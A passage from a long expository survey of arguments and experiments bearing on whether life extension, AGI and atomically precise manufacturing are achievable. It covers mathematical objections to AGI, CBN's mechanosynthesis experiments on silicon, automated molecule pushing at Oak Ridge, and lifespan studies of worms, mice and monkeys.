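Here *f* is a cell's ability to compete, *F* is the average of *f*, and the two *d* terms are the average losses from damage. The covariance, cov, is positive if cells with more of a trait tend to compete better and negative if they tend to compete worse. Competition therefore raises average vigour, because vigorous cells compete better, and lowers average cooperation, because cooperative cells compete worse.

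If α is zero, damage reduces both vigour and cooperation, and nothing replaces the sluggish cells. If α is large enough to maintain vigour, cooperation falls faster. Nelson and Masel conclude that a body can trade one kind of decline for the other but cannot avoid both. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is consistent with this. Its adult body cells do not divide, so they cannot compete, and it gets tumours only in the cells that produce eggs and sperm.

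In a simulation of this trade-off, each cell had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming sluggish and a one in 100,000 chance of becoming cancerous at each step. Without competition between cells, only about 37% would still be vigorous after 1,000 steps. Mild competition cleared out sluggish cells and postponed the decline, but cancerous cells eventually took over. Requiring two mutations to disable a cell instead of one postponed the decline further but did not prevent it.

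The theorem is about whether a body declines, not how fast. Nelson and Masel accept that defences against cancer might slow ageing, "perhaps even to negligible rates." A later paper, *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition*, presents a model in which organisms live longer and develop cancer later because their cells alternate between competing and cooperating. Someone who wanted to live for 500 years could accept the theorem and still hope to decline slowly enough.

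Josh Mitteldorf and Gregory Fahy disputed even the qualitative conclusion in a 2018 letter to the same journal, *Questioning the inevitability of aging*. They argued that even if competition between cells cannot keep a body young, other mechanisms might. Immune cells also find and kill both sluggish and cancerous cells, and the body can make damaged cells destroy themselves. The freshwater polyp *Hydra* continually replaces its cells, and it dies so rarely in the laboratory that biologists estimate 5% of a group would still be alive after 1,400 years.

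Nelson and Masel answer the point about internal defences by pointing out that the cells that carry out repairs also accumulate damage, and that a cell that ignores a signal to self-destruct gains an advantage over those that respond to it. They can also treat *Hydra* as a case of very slow ageing. This is consistent with their argument, but it makes the claim that ageing is inevitable difficult to test, since no study lasts long enough to distinguish a negligible decline from none.

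Nelson and Masel's model assumes that all replacement cells come from the same ageing body, which is important for medicine because treatment could add cells from outside. Publicity for the paper, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Theorizing that Aging is an Emergent Property of Cellular Competition*, went well beyond the model in stating that stopping ageing "can't be done by natural selection or by anything else." The equations don't include medical treatment. Nelson and Masel note that competition keeps working only with a "continuous influx of nondegraded cells", which a body cannot supply for ever from its own stem cells. A laboratory might supply them from frozen stocks.

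If damage disables a fraction μ of working cells at each step and doctors replace a fraction *r* of all cells, chosen at random, with undamaged ones, the share of working cells settles at *r*/(*r* + μ). If μ is one in 1,000 and *r* is one in 100, that share stays at about 91% indefinitely. Treatment must also remove cancerous cells faster than they multiply. A tumour that doubles every 100 days grows by about 0.7% a day, so random replacement would have to cover more than 0.7% of all cells each day. A treatment that recognised cancer cells could replace far fewer.

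Nelson and Masel explain that family lines outlast their ageing members because every generation starts from a single cell, and selection removes the lines that carry too much damage. A laboratory could likewise grow many colonies from single cells, test them and keep the healthy ones.

None of this shows that outside repair would work in people. The brain is the hardest case, because the connections between its cells hold a person's memories. Replacing the cells wholesale might destroy the person even if the body survived, so doctors might have to repair them in place. That is a serious practical obstacle, but it does not follow from the mathematics of competition.

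### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The best-known argument that computers cannot match human thought starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take any consistent set of rules, *F*, that a computer could follow and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. There is a true sentence, *G*, that *F* cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that minds therefore differ from machines, and Roger Penrose later developed the argument:

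1. Suppose that the rules *F* capture everything a human mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician can see that *G* is true.
3. *F* cannot prove *G*.
4. So *F* does not capture everything the mathematician can prove, whatever rules we choose.

The standard reply is that the mathematician cannot see that *G* is true without knowing that *F* is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *G* is true *if* *F* is consistent, and a computer following *F* can prove that too. Nobody could check the consistency of rules complicated enough to describe a human brain, and people often do hold contradictory beliefs. The argument therefore depends on people having a certainty about their own reasoning that they do not seem to have.

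Even a sound version of Penrose's argument would leave a way to build AGI. Penrose allows that thinking may be a kind of computation that ordinary computers cannot perform, as Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Engineers could then try to build a different kind of machine that used the same physics as the brain.

### The Ingenia theorem

A more recent paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), accepts that thought is computation but argues that nobody could find the right program by training. It describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples of what people do in different situations as she has time for. She can also use any machine learning method, including methods not yet invented. The paper argues that if even she cannot succeed, real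 engineers with messy data have no chance.

Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some set length, that behaves like a person. Let *s* be a situation, *B* the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the subset that people might display in *s*. The program has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the score from choosing at random and *n* measures how long a description the situation needs. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, provided that it shrinks no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. If people might do 10 of 1,000 possible things, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too quickly either.

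This low bar makes the theorem striking, because van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that even such a feeble imitation is out of reach. The proof works by showing that a fast way to do Dr. Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution:

1. In the problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives examples of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin flip. The solver must say which.
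2. Give the examples to Dr. Ingenia's learning method and test the program it returns on new examples.
3. If the program beats chance, a perfect one must exist. If many attempts all fail, there is almost certainly none.
4. So a fast learning method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
5. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to thousands of other problems that seem to have none.
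6. So, on standard assumptions, no fast learning method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and call such systems decoys. They do not deny that today's systems perform impressively, but they argue that this performance cannot scale up to a human mind.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, observes that the examples come from human behaviour in the story, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof does not show that a fast learner of human behaviour would provide a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance.

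To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also show that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, which computers have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

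The proof does establish that no method can quickly learn *every* pattern that a short, fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known results of that kind since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Encryption provides examples of patterns that are hard to learn, since its output looks like noise to a learner without the key. Human behaviour is far more orderly. Chess players obey the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow grammar, so a learning method can suit human behaviour even if it is useless on arbitrary strings. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because their structure matched that of natural images.

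The dispute therefore depends on whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases. A defender of the theorem could argue that it is, because people can carry out any algorithm when given instructions, including those that produce unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and usually carry out such algorithms on paper. The task may become easy to learn if the data include the written steps. Without them, the task is unnatural, like asking a machine to guess the output of a secret code, which no person could do either.

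The theorem also falls short as a forecast because NP-hardness results describe how the worst case grows as *n* increases without limit, while people only face situations of limited size. It doesn't establish how long training would take at that size. Moreover, children learn to behave like people from far less data than Dr. Ingenia has. Evolution has prepared their brains for this, but engineers are free to build in a good starting point too.

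Guerzhoy claims only that it remains an open question whether training can produce AGI, and that repairing the proof would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach the same conclusion from the nature of the brain, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument, which in outline is:

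1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain.
2. To do that, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system accurately enough.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on a long history, not just its last state, and for which averages lose essential information. They add that the errors in any approximate model grow exponentially. An error of one part in a billion that doubles at each step becomes as large as the quantity itself after 30 steps.

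Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, objects that "cannot" could mean either that no known mathematics can model the brain or that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim but mostly give evidence for the first, often in phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics". They grant that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but they think the necessary advance would have to exceed the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. This is an appeal to authority, and Landgrebe and Smith have no proof comparable to Turing's about whether programs eventually stop. Turing showed that assuming a program could decide this for every program leads to a contradiction.

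The bigger weakness is the claim that AGI requires emulating the brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means copying its inner workings in detail, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. AGI needs only the results, and only within the range that people achieve. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough.

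An AI system has to behave intelligently but doesn't have to predict what one particular brain would have done, so exponentially growing errors matter less than they seem to. Weather simulation is similar. Small errors grow too fast for forecasters to say whether it will rain in a given town three months from now, but their programs can still produce three months of realistic weather.

Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport notes that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and a critic who wants to keep the argument now has to base it on understanding rather than performance.

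### Whether people are generally intelligent

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected to the idea of AGI on the grounds that even people do not have general intelligence. He argued that humans are highly specialised for the physical and social world, and seem general to themselves only because they cannot conceive of the problems they are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

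LeCun supported his view by comparing the number of ways to classify visual signals with the number of possible brains. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two classes. Describing all the connections in a brain takes perhaps 10¹⁶ bits, so no more than about 2^(10¹⁶) different brains are possible. Almost all the ways of sorting the signals are therefore impossible for any brain.

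The count is right, and it is also relevant to the Ingenia theorem, since people would fail to learn most arbitrary patterns too. But it does not show that AGI is impossible, because a machine can match people without solving problems that no person can solve. LeCun expects machines to equal and surpass human abilities, and said his disagreement with Hassabis was largely about vocabulary. They disagree about whether "general" means able to do everything or able to do what people do.

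### What a full proof would have to cover

The arguments against the three goals each exclude only one route to a goal or one idealised version of it. The excluded routes include gripping single atoms and keeping a body young through competition among its own cells. The idealised versions include a learner that can master any pattern and a perfect model of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, but the case against those machines is broader, because conservation of energy rules out every design.

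Jones's objections to stiff diamond machinery should considerably reduce the hopes of anyone who expected assemblers to come mainly from that approach, even though they don't apply to softer designs. It is harder to tell how much the arguments about AI should lower expectations, because few of them specify how much data or computing power would be too little. Guerzhoy restated a range of sceptical arguments about language models in the terms of computer science and found that many of them amount to one claim, that the models cannot learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. He thinks that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, it will probably appear before a formal proof that such a system is possible.

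## Laboratory attempts to build with single atoms and molecules

Drexler and Smalley left open which reactions a machine can carry out reliably by pressing molecules together, and for years chemists had few experiments on the question. Since August 2025, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has published experiments that place carbon atoms and remove silicon atoms at chosen spots. These are the most direct tests so far of mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking a chemical bond at a chosen site by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules.

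### How a needle images and moves atoms

Most of this work uses a scanning tunnelling microscope. Researchers bring a sharp needle, called the tip, to within about a nanometre of a conducting surface and apply a small voltage. Electrons then cross the gap by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets them pass through a barrier they lack the energy to get over. As *Nanoelectronics* (2012) explains, the microscope moves the tip sideways while adjusting its height to keep the current constant, and a map of those heights is roughly a picture of the surface.

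The current changes about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres of height, so nearly all of it flows through whichever atom of the tip sticks out furthest. Even a misshapen tip can therefore work well. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), a review of two decades of work at the University of Nottingham, includes an electron microscope picture of a badly mangled tip that had produced images of single atoms and moved caesium atoms precisely.

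The tip of a scanning tunneling microscope can drag or push an atom across a metal surface when it comes very close to the atom. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used this method to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on nickel. The atoms sat in shallow dips in the surface, which held them so weakly that they stayed in place only in extreme cold. Sliding an atom from one dip to another formed no new chemical bond.

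Making a chosen bond is harder because the tip must deposit or remove an atom, which changes the tip. Researchers also usually prepare tips by pressing them into the surface until they produce sharp images, so they rarely know which atoms are at the end. Alonso Perez and colleagues say the tip is the reason researchers slide atoms far more often than they transfer them. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, also point in particular directions, so the result depends on the angle of approach and the neighbouring atoms.

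The Nottingham group saw the effect of neighbours on clean silicon, where the top atoms form pairs that tilt like seesaws. They could flip a chosen pair by pulling on it with an atomic force microscope, which senses forces instead of currents. But in hundreds of attempts on the surface's natural pattern, they never flipped one pair without disturbing another.

### The first bonds and Moriarty's challenge

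In 1999 H. J. Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a single iron atom on a silver surface. A year later Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues stripped the iodine from two ring-shaped molecules on copper, slid the rings together and joined them. Both teams relied on voltage and current, as well as mechanical positioning, to carry out the reactions.

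Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues came closer to mechanosynthesis in 2008. They pressed a tip against a surface containing tin and silicon until the atom at the end of the tip changed places with the one below. They repeated the exchange to write silicon patterns on a background of tin, and the process kept restoring the tip. Alonso Perez and colleagues admire this control but regard tin and silicon as a lucky combination, and think the method does not transfer readily to other materials. In 2017 two groups moved a single hydrogen atom from a tip to a chosen silicon atom, which the Nottingham researchers had tried and failed to do.

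Philip Moriarty, a physicist in the Nottingham group, had argued since the mid-2000s that the debate over assemblers needed experiments of this kind. He did so in letters to Chris Phoenix, a supporter of Drexler, and in a public debate with other supporters at Nottingham in 2005. He accepted that mechanosynthesis broke no physical law, but he objected that Drexler's supporters relied on calculations with an ideal tip, whereas real tips are irregular and change during use. He wanted them to specify a reaction on a particular surface in enough detail for someone to try it. In 2008 a British research council awarded Moriarty about £1.7 million for such experiments, including tests of reactions on diamond that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had proposed from computer models.

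The group's latest experiments with copper show that the tip is still a problem. The researchers load a tip by pushing it a few nanometres into a copper surface, then lower it again to deposit atoms. They once deposited five single atoms in a row, but usually a clump of two or more soon follows. Even so, lowering atoms from the tip has produced an arrangement that sliding cannot. When the researchers slid a third copper atom up to a pair, the three always formed a straight line, but when they lowered the third atom from the tip, the three formed a compact triangle. They also have tentative evidence of a four-atom cluster that is not flat.

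### Turning the microscope upside down

Freitas and Merkle, two of the people whose calculations Moriarty wanted to test, co-wrote CBN's experimental papers and so have helped to test the general idea. The company published little until recently. Damian Allis, a chemist there, writes that academic papers on this line of research almost disappeared after 2011 and that "lots and lots" of patent applications replaced them.

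CBN deals with the unknown tip by using molecules of known structure as tools. Huff, Blue and colleagues (2025) described the first in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*. It is a germanium atom with four short arms, each a carbon atom with two hydrogens and an iodine atom at the end. Three arms bond to a silicon surface and the fourth points upwards. Removing the fourth arm's iodine exposes a radical, an atom with an unpaired electron that readily forms a bond. The paper also lists requirements for a good tool, including a rigid body, flexible legs that match the spacing of the surface atoms, and a reactive end that other molecules can reach. The team had not yet built anything with this tool.

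Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) then introduced a new arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. In an ordinary scanning tunneling microscope, a sharp tip scans a flat surface. CBN's probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. The team heats its point to 1,200 °C for five minutes to produce a clean, flat end tens of nanometres across. A tool molecule standing on the sample below serves as the sharp tip. When the probe passes over the molecule, current flows through it, and the image shows the flat end of the probe.

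The team also builds on that flat end. Many tool molecules stand on the sample, so the team can use one to change the flat end, then move to another to inspect the result. Because the molecules are identical, the team knows which atoms are at the sharp end, as long as it chooses molecules that stand upright.

The body of the tool in this experiment is a small cage of nine carbon atoms and one germanium atom. Three legs hold it to the silicon, and two carbon atoms capped with iodine stick up from the germanium. The team coated the probe with hydrogen, used a higher voltage to strip the iodine from a tool, then set the voltage to zero. They moved the probe 0.2 nanometres towards the tool, withdrew it and looked for a change. They repeated this, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, until the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the probe. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

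According to the calculations, mechanical movement was enough because bringing the probe closer lowers and eventually removes the energy barrier that the hydrogen atom has to cross. With the probe further away, the barrier is about 1.2 electronvolts. That is roughly 3,000 times the typical thermal energy at the experiment's temperature, 4.4 degrees above absolute zero, so the atom would never cross by chance.

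### Adding carbon two atoms at a time

Removing an atom is only half of construction. In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported adding carbon, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. The team proceeds as follows:

1. Use a voltage pulse to knock two hydrogen atoms off the probe, one on each side of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
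2. Move away from the building site and strip the iodine from a tool, exposing its pair of carbon atoms.
3. Line up the tool with the middle of the gap and set the voltage to zero.
4. Bring the probe and tool together, withdraw and take an image. Repeat this 0.05 nanometres deeper each time until the image changes.
5. Move the probe over a fresh tool and take a clearer image of the result.

In the team's simulations, the outer carbon atom first bonds to one of the bare silicon atoms. As the probe withdraws, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the free end of the carbon pair swings across to the second silicon atom, so that the pair bridges the trough. The team calculated strengths of 5.20 electronvolts for the carbon–germanium bond and 5.14 for the carbon–silicon bond. These values are too close to predict which bond would break, and if anything they suggest the carbon–silicon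 bond would. In the laboratory, the carbon–germanium bond broke nearly every time, as intended. Moriarty was therefore right to demand experiments, even though the result here was better than the calculation suggested.

The team repeated the procedure with fresh tools to arrange nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. Pairs placed this way stayed intact for days to weeks at about 4 degrees above absolute zero.

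To grow a chain, the team aims a new tool at a carbon pair that is already in place. The two pairs bond, the tool lets go, and a chain of four carbon atoms bridges the trough. Cowie and colleagues found no earlier report of this structure on silicon. They built two such chains side by side in four transfers and counted how often each step worked:

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
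|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates implies that about 70% of attempts at the eight-atom pattern would finish without a mistake. In nine of the 351 trials, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom from the surface instead of depositing its carbon there. The last step may be the least reliable because of crowding. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool sometimes bonds to the finished chain, or that the growing chain joins its neighbour. If so, denser structures will be harder to build, though 32 trials are too few to establish a trend.

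These success rates are remarkable for single-molecule chemistry but low for manufacturing. At 97% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is about one in 17 trillion. For an even chance, each step would have to succeed about 99.93% of the time, unless the builder could find and repair errors.

Identifying the products also takes some inference, because the images do not show individual carbon atoms clearly. Cowie and colleagues rely on changes in the tool, agreement with simulated images and the elimination of other structures. *Electron-Induced Formation of C₂ on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (MacLean, Savoie and colleagues, 2026), also from CBN, reports making the same bridging pair on bare silicon by a different method. The four-atom chain is less certain. Its simulated image contains a feature that the real one lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute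 to limited resolution.

Alonso Perez and colleagues warn that "the most misleading images are often those that directly confirm our expectations." About ten years ago, they and others saw bright lines between molecules exactly where they expected hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between molecules. Later work showed that a flexible molecule on the end of the tip can produce such lines even where no bond exists. CBN's evidence is stronger than a single image, but an independent laboratory should still repeat the work.

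### Taking silicon away

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (June 2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues tried the same tool on silicon without a hydrogen coating. The tool deposited its pair of carbon atoms in only 107 of 197 trials (54%) and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. On bare silicon, the carbon can also settle in several positions. A hydrogen coating avoids much of this by leaving only the chosen atoms free to react. On coated silicon, the hydrogen did much of the guiding in a vacuum, whereas Smalley thought that guiding a reaction required something like an enzyme in a liquid.

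The team then designed a tool specifically to remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly (about 5.49 electronvolts instead of 5.21), and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 at 77 degrees, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Even with no failures in 163 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%.

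With the first tool, the team rarely managed more than about five targeted steps in a row. With the second, they removed about ten silicon atoms to make an L-shaped hole. When one attempt left a loose silicon atom on the surface, they removed it with another tool, a simple form of error correction.

CBN's experiments now cover removing hydrogen, attaching carbon to silicon, attaching carbon to carbon and removing silicon. They are good evidence that mechanical positioning can control some covalent reactions without an enzyme or water. But CBN hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing, has filed patents on the work and treats the underlying data as its intellectual property. Academics can request data, but outsiders have so far had to rely largely on what the company chose to publish.

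### A machine that learns to push molecules

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have tried to reduce the hours that people spend operating the microscope. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes software that pushes carbon monoxide molecules across copper. An image-recognition program finds the molecules, and another program assigns each one to a target. A third chooses the voltage, current and speed for each push. It learned from recorded attempts by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for good results. Moving a molecule part of the way earned up to 10 points, and reaching the target earned 100.

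Molecules sometimes got stuck, so the software aimed slightly past the target or pushed them along the rows of copper atoms, where movement is easier. The software arranged 37 molecules in a pattern that made electrons at the copper surface behave somewhat like those in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The system was only partly automatic, because an operator had to restore the tip when it changed.

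AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), which covers the journal version of the work, reports that the construction took about 900 attempts over 25 hours. That works out at about 24 attempts and 40 minutes per molecule. The article first says that no human operator was needed, but later mentions the same repairs to the tip.

The Oak Ridge structure contains twice as many molecules as CBN's X contains carbon atoms, but the two results are hard to compare by size because the Oak Ridge team slid whole molecules over a metal without bonding them to each other, while CBN made new covalent bonds. Similar software might speed up CBN's work, though it would have to detect failed reactions as well as misplaced molecules.

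### The distance to a factory

A milligram of carbon, roughly a grain or two of sugar by weight, contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms. One tip placing one atom per second would need about 1.6 trillion years to assemble it, more than 100 times the age of the universe. At Oak Ridge's pace of 40 minutes per molecule, the same number of placements would take about 2,400 times as long.

Finishing in a year at one atom per second per tip would take about 1.6 trillion tips. Making that many may be possible. Barrera and colleagues made a small test array of silicon tips about 4 micrometres apart, and at that spacing 1.6 trillion would fit on 25 square metres. But the tips in such an array all move together. If each one failed in 3% of its steps, errors would soon spoil almost every copy. To correct them, each tip would need to move independently, detect what had happened and try again.

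If tips could build more tips, about 41 doublings would produce 1.6 trillion from one, but this would be practical only if the machines were already very fast. If a tip and the machinery to move it contained a billion atoms, about as many as a cube of diamond 180 nanometres wide, then at one atom per second each doubling would take 32 years and all 41 would take about 1,300. At a million atoms per second, the rate in *Nanosystems*, each doubling would take about 17 minutes.

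Supplying CBN's tools would be a smaller problem. Each tool deposits two carbon atoms and is then used up, but depositing a milligram of carbon would take only about 20 milligrams of tools if none were wasted. Chemists make the tools in flasks by ordinary methods.

No one has yet used mechanosynthesis to build a solid three-dimensional part. CBN's largest carbon structures are patterns one unit high, and the longest chain has four atoms. No one has built a moving machine this way either, even one as simple as a bearing, or used a mechanosynthesis tool to make another. The experiments take place near absolute zero or at liquid-nitrogen temperature, while the factories in *Nanosystems* would run at room temperature.

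### Starting from proteins and DNA

Another possible route starts with molecules that assemble themselves. Drexler proposed in 1981 that engineers could design proteins as the first molecular machines and use them to build better ones. At the time, nobody could reliably predict how a new protein would fold. Researchers can now design many proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

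DNA is easier to design with because its strands pair up by simple rules. In 2006 Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami, in which about 200 short strands fold one long strand, roughly 7,000 letters long, into a chosen shape about 100 nanometres across. Random motion brings the strands into place, so no one has to position the atoms, and many copies can form at once in a tube of liquid. A milligram of these shapes contains more than 100 trillion copies.

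In 2018 researchers in Munich used electric fields to swing a 25-nanometre DNA arm between chosen positions. Chemists have also made a small synthetic machine in which a ring travels along a molecular rod, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. It works much more slowly than a ribosome, but it shows that people can build a crude machine that carries out programmed chemistry.

Self-assembly can produce structures in large numbers, but with much less precision. DNA and protein structures are flexible, and most of them need water. On a typical DNA origami sheet, researchers can choose positions about 6 nanometres apart, some 40 times the length of a carbon–carbon bond. To reach the diamond-building factories in Drexler's *Nanosystems* by this route, engineers would have to use soft machines to make stiffer ones, and eventually machines that work without water. If Jones is right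 that soft machines are the better design at this scale, this route could lead to useful molecular manufacturing without ever producing such factories.

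## Experiments on slowing or reversing ageing

Biologists have deliberately lengthened the lives of laboratory animals many times, so life extension, unlike molecular nanotechnology, has had some success, at least on a small scale. The biggest gains have been in a tiny worm. Gains in mice have been much smaller, and the two main studies in monkeys disagreed. No one has yet shown that any treatment makes people live longer by slowing their ageing.

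### From worms to mice

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* normally lives two or three weeks. Bharill, Ayyadevara and colleagues studied worms with a mutation that cuts short the gene *age-1* in *Extreme Depletion of PIP3 Accompanies the Increased Life Span and Stress Tolerance* (2013). These worms live about ten times as long as normal, the largest increase then documented for a single mutation. In 2008 the same laboratory had reported a median adult lifespan of 145 to 190 days for these worms and a nearly tenfold gain in maximum lifespan.

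The gene *age-1* codes for an enzyme that makes PIP₃, a molecule that relays insulin-like signals inside cells and so promotes growth. The long-lived mutants had at most about 1.4% of the normal amount. The mutation's full effect appears only in the second generation, probably because the first still gets some of the enzyme or its products from the mother's egg. Tazearslan, Ayyadevara and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Feedback between Transcriptional and Kinase Suppression in Nematodes with Extraordinary Longevity*, found that second-generation mutants also resist stress far better than normal worms. But they develop very slowly and are infertile.

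Worms may be unusually easy to alter in this way. When food is scarce, a young worm can stop developing and survive for months in a dormant form, and weak insulin-like signalling helps to trigger the change. The mutation may switch on part of the same survival programme in adults. People have no such dormant form, so there is little reason to expect the same mutation to extend human life tenfold.

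Bharill and colleagues also tried to imitate the mutation with drugs that interfere with the same signals. In groups of about 20 to 60 normal worms, the best drugs lengthened life by 7–14%, and several had no effect.

Rapamycin, which doctors use to suppress the immune system after organ transplants, is the best-tested drug in mice. It blocks mTORC1, a group of proteins that promotes cell growth when nutrients are plentiful. The US National Institute on Aging's Interventions Testing Program tests each drug at three laboratories, using mice of mixed ancestry so that the results don't depend on one inbred strain. In 2009 the program reported an experiment with about 1,900 treated and untreated mice. The researchers had trouble making rapamycin stable in food, so treatment began only at 20 months, roughly equivalent to 60 years in a person.

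Even so, rapamycin lengthened the mice's lives. Maximum lifespan rose by 9% in males and 14% in females, according to the review *Nutrient-Response Pathways in Healthspan and Lifespan Regulation*, and average lifespan rose by similar amounts. According to *Bench to bedside*, a 2026 review of rapamycin research, at least twelve other groups have since tested the drug's effect on mouse lifespan, which makes it the most reproducible drug of its kind.

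Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025), in *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, added a second drug. Trametinib is a cancer treatment that blocks another branch of the same growth signals. The team divided 876 mice into four groups, with 98 to 121 animals of each sex in each group, and began treatment at six months. One group received neither drug. The others lived longer by these amounts:

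| Treatment | Females, median | Females, maximum | Males, median | Males, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trametinib | 7.2% | no clear gain | 10.2% | 15.8% |
| Rapamycin | 17.4% | 16.5% | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| Both | 34.9% | 32.4% | 27.4% | 26.1% |

In males, the combined gain in median lifespan is close to the sum of the separate gains. In females it is larger than the sum, but statistical tests showed no clear sign that either drug strengthened the other's effect.

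It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from slower ageing. At 24 months, about half of the untreated females and 70% of the untreated males had liver tumours. Both drugs act against cancer, and mice on the combination had fewer liver tumours. An animal that usually gets cancer will live longer on a cancer drug even if the rest of its body ages at the normal speed. However, the combination also reduced inflammation in the brain, kidneys and muscles, which drugs that only fought tumours would not obviously do. The treatments did not improve endurance on a treadmill or coordination on a rotating rod, and rapamycin raised blood sugar in old mice.

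Mutations extend life far less in mice than in worms. Dwarf mice that lack growth hormone from birth are among the longest-lived mutant mice, and they live about one and a half times as long as normal mice, whereas the mutant worms live ten times as long as normal worms. The drug results show no such drop. The PI3K drugs added at most 14% to lifespan in worms, while two drugs added up to 35% in mice. Gkioni and colleagues note that a combination of rapamycin, trametinib and lithium added 48% in fruit flies. These comparisons involve different drugs and doses, so they do not show that drugs work equally well in every species. They do suggest that the tenfold figure is a poor guide to what a drug could do in people, because it comes from worms that lacked a gene throughout development.

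### Two monkey studies

Researchers have known since the 1930s that rats live longer if they eat less but still get enough nutrients. In some strains of mice, this calorie restriction extends lifespan by 30% or more. In the late 1980s two American teams began testing it in rhesus monkeys, which are much closer to people than rodents are and can live for about 40 years. The University of Wisconsin studied 76 monkeys and the National Institute on Aging about 120. Both aimed to cut food intake by around 30%.

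In 2009 the Wisconsin team reported that 37% of its control monkeys had died of age-related causes, compared with 13% of those on restricted diets. In 2012 the National Institute on Aging team reported no difference in survival between its two groups. The teams then combined their data and in 2017 published a joint explanation of their conflicting results.
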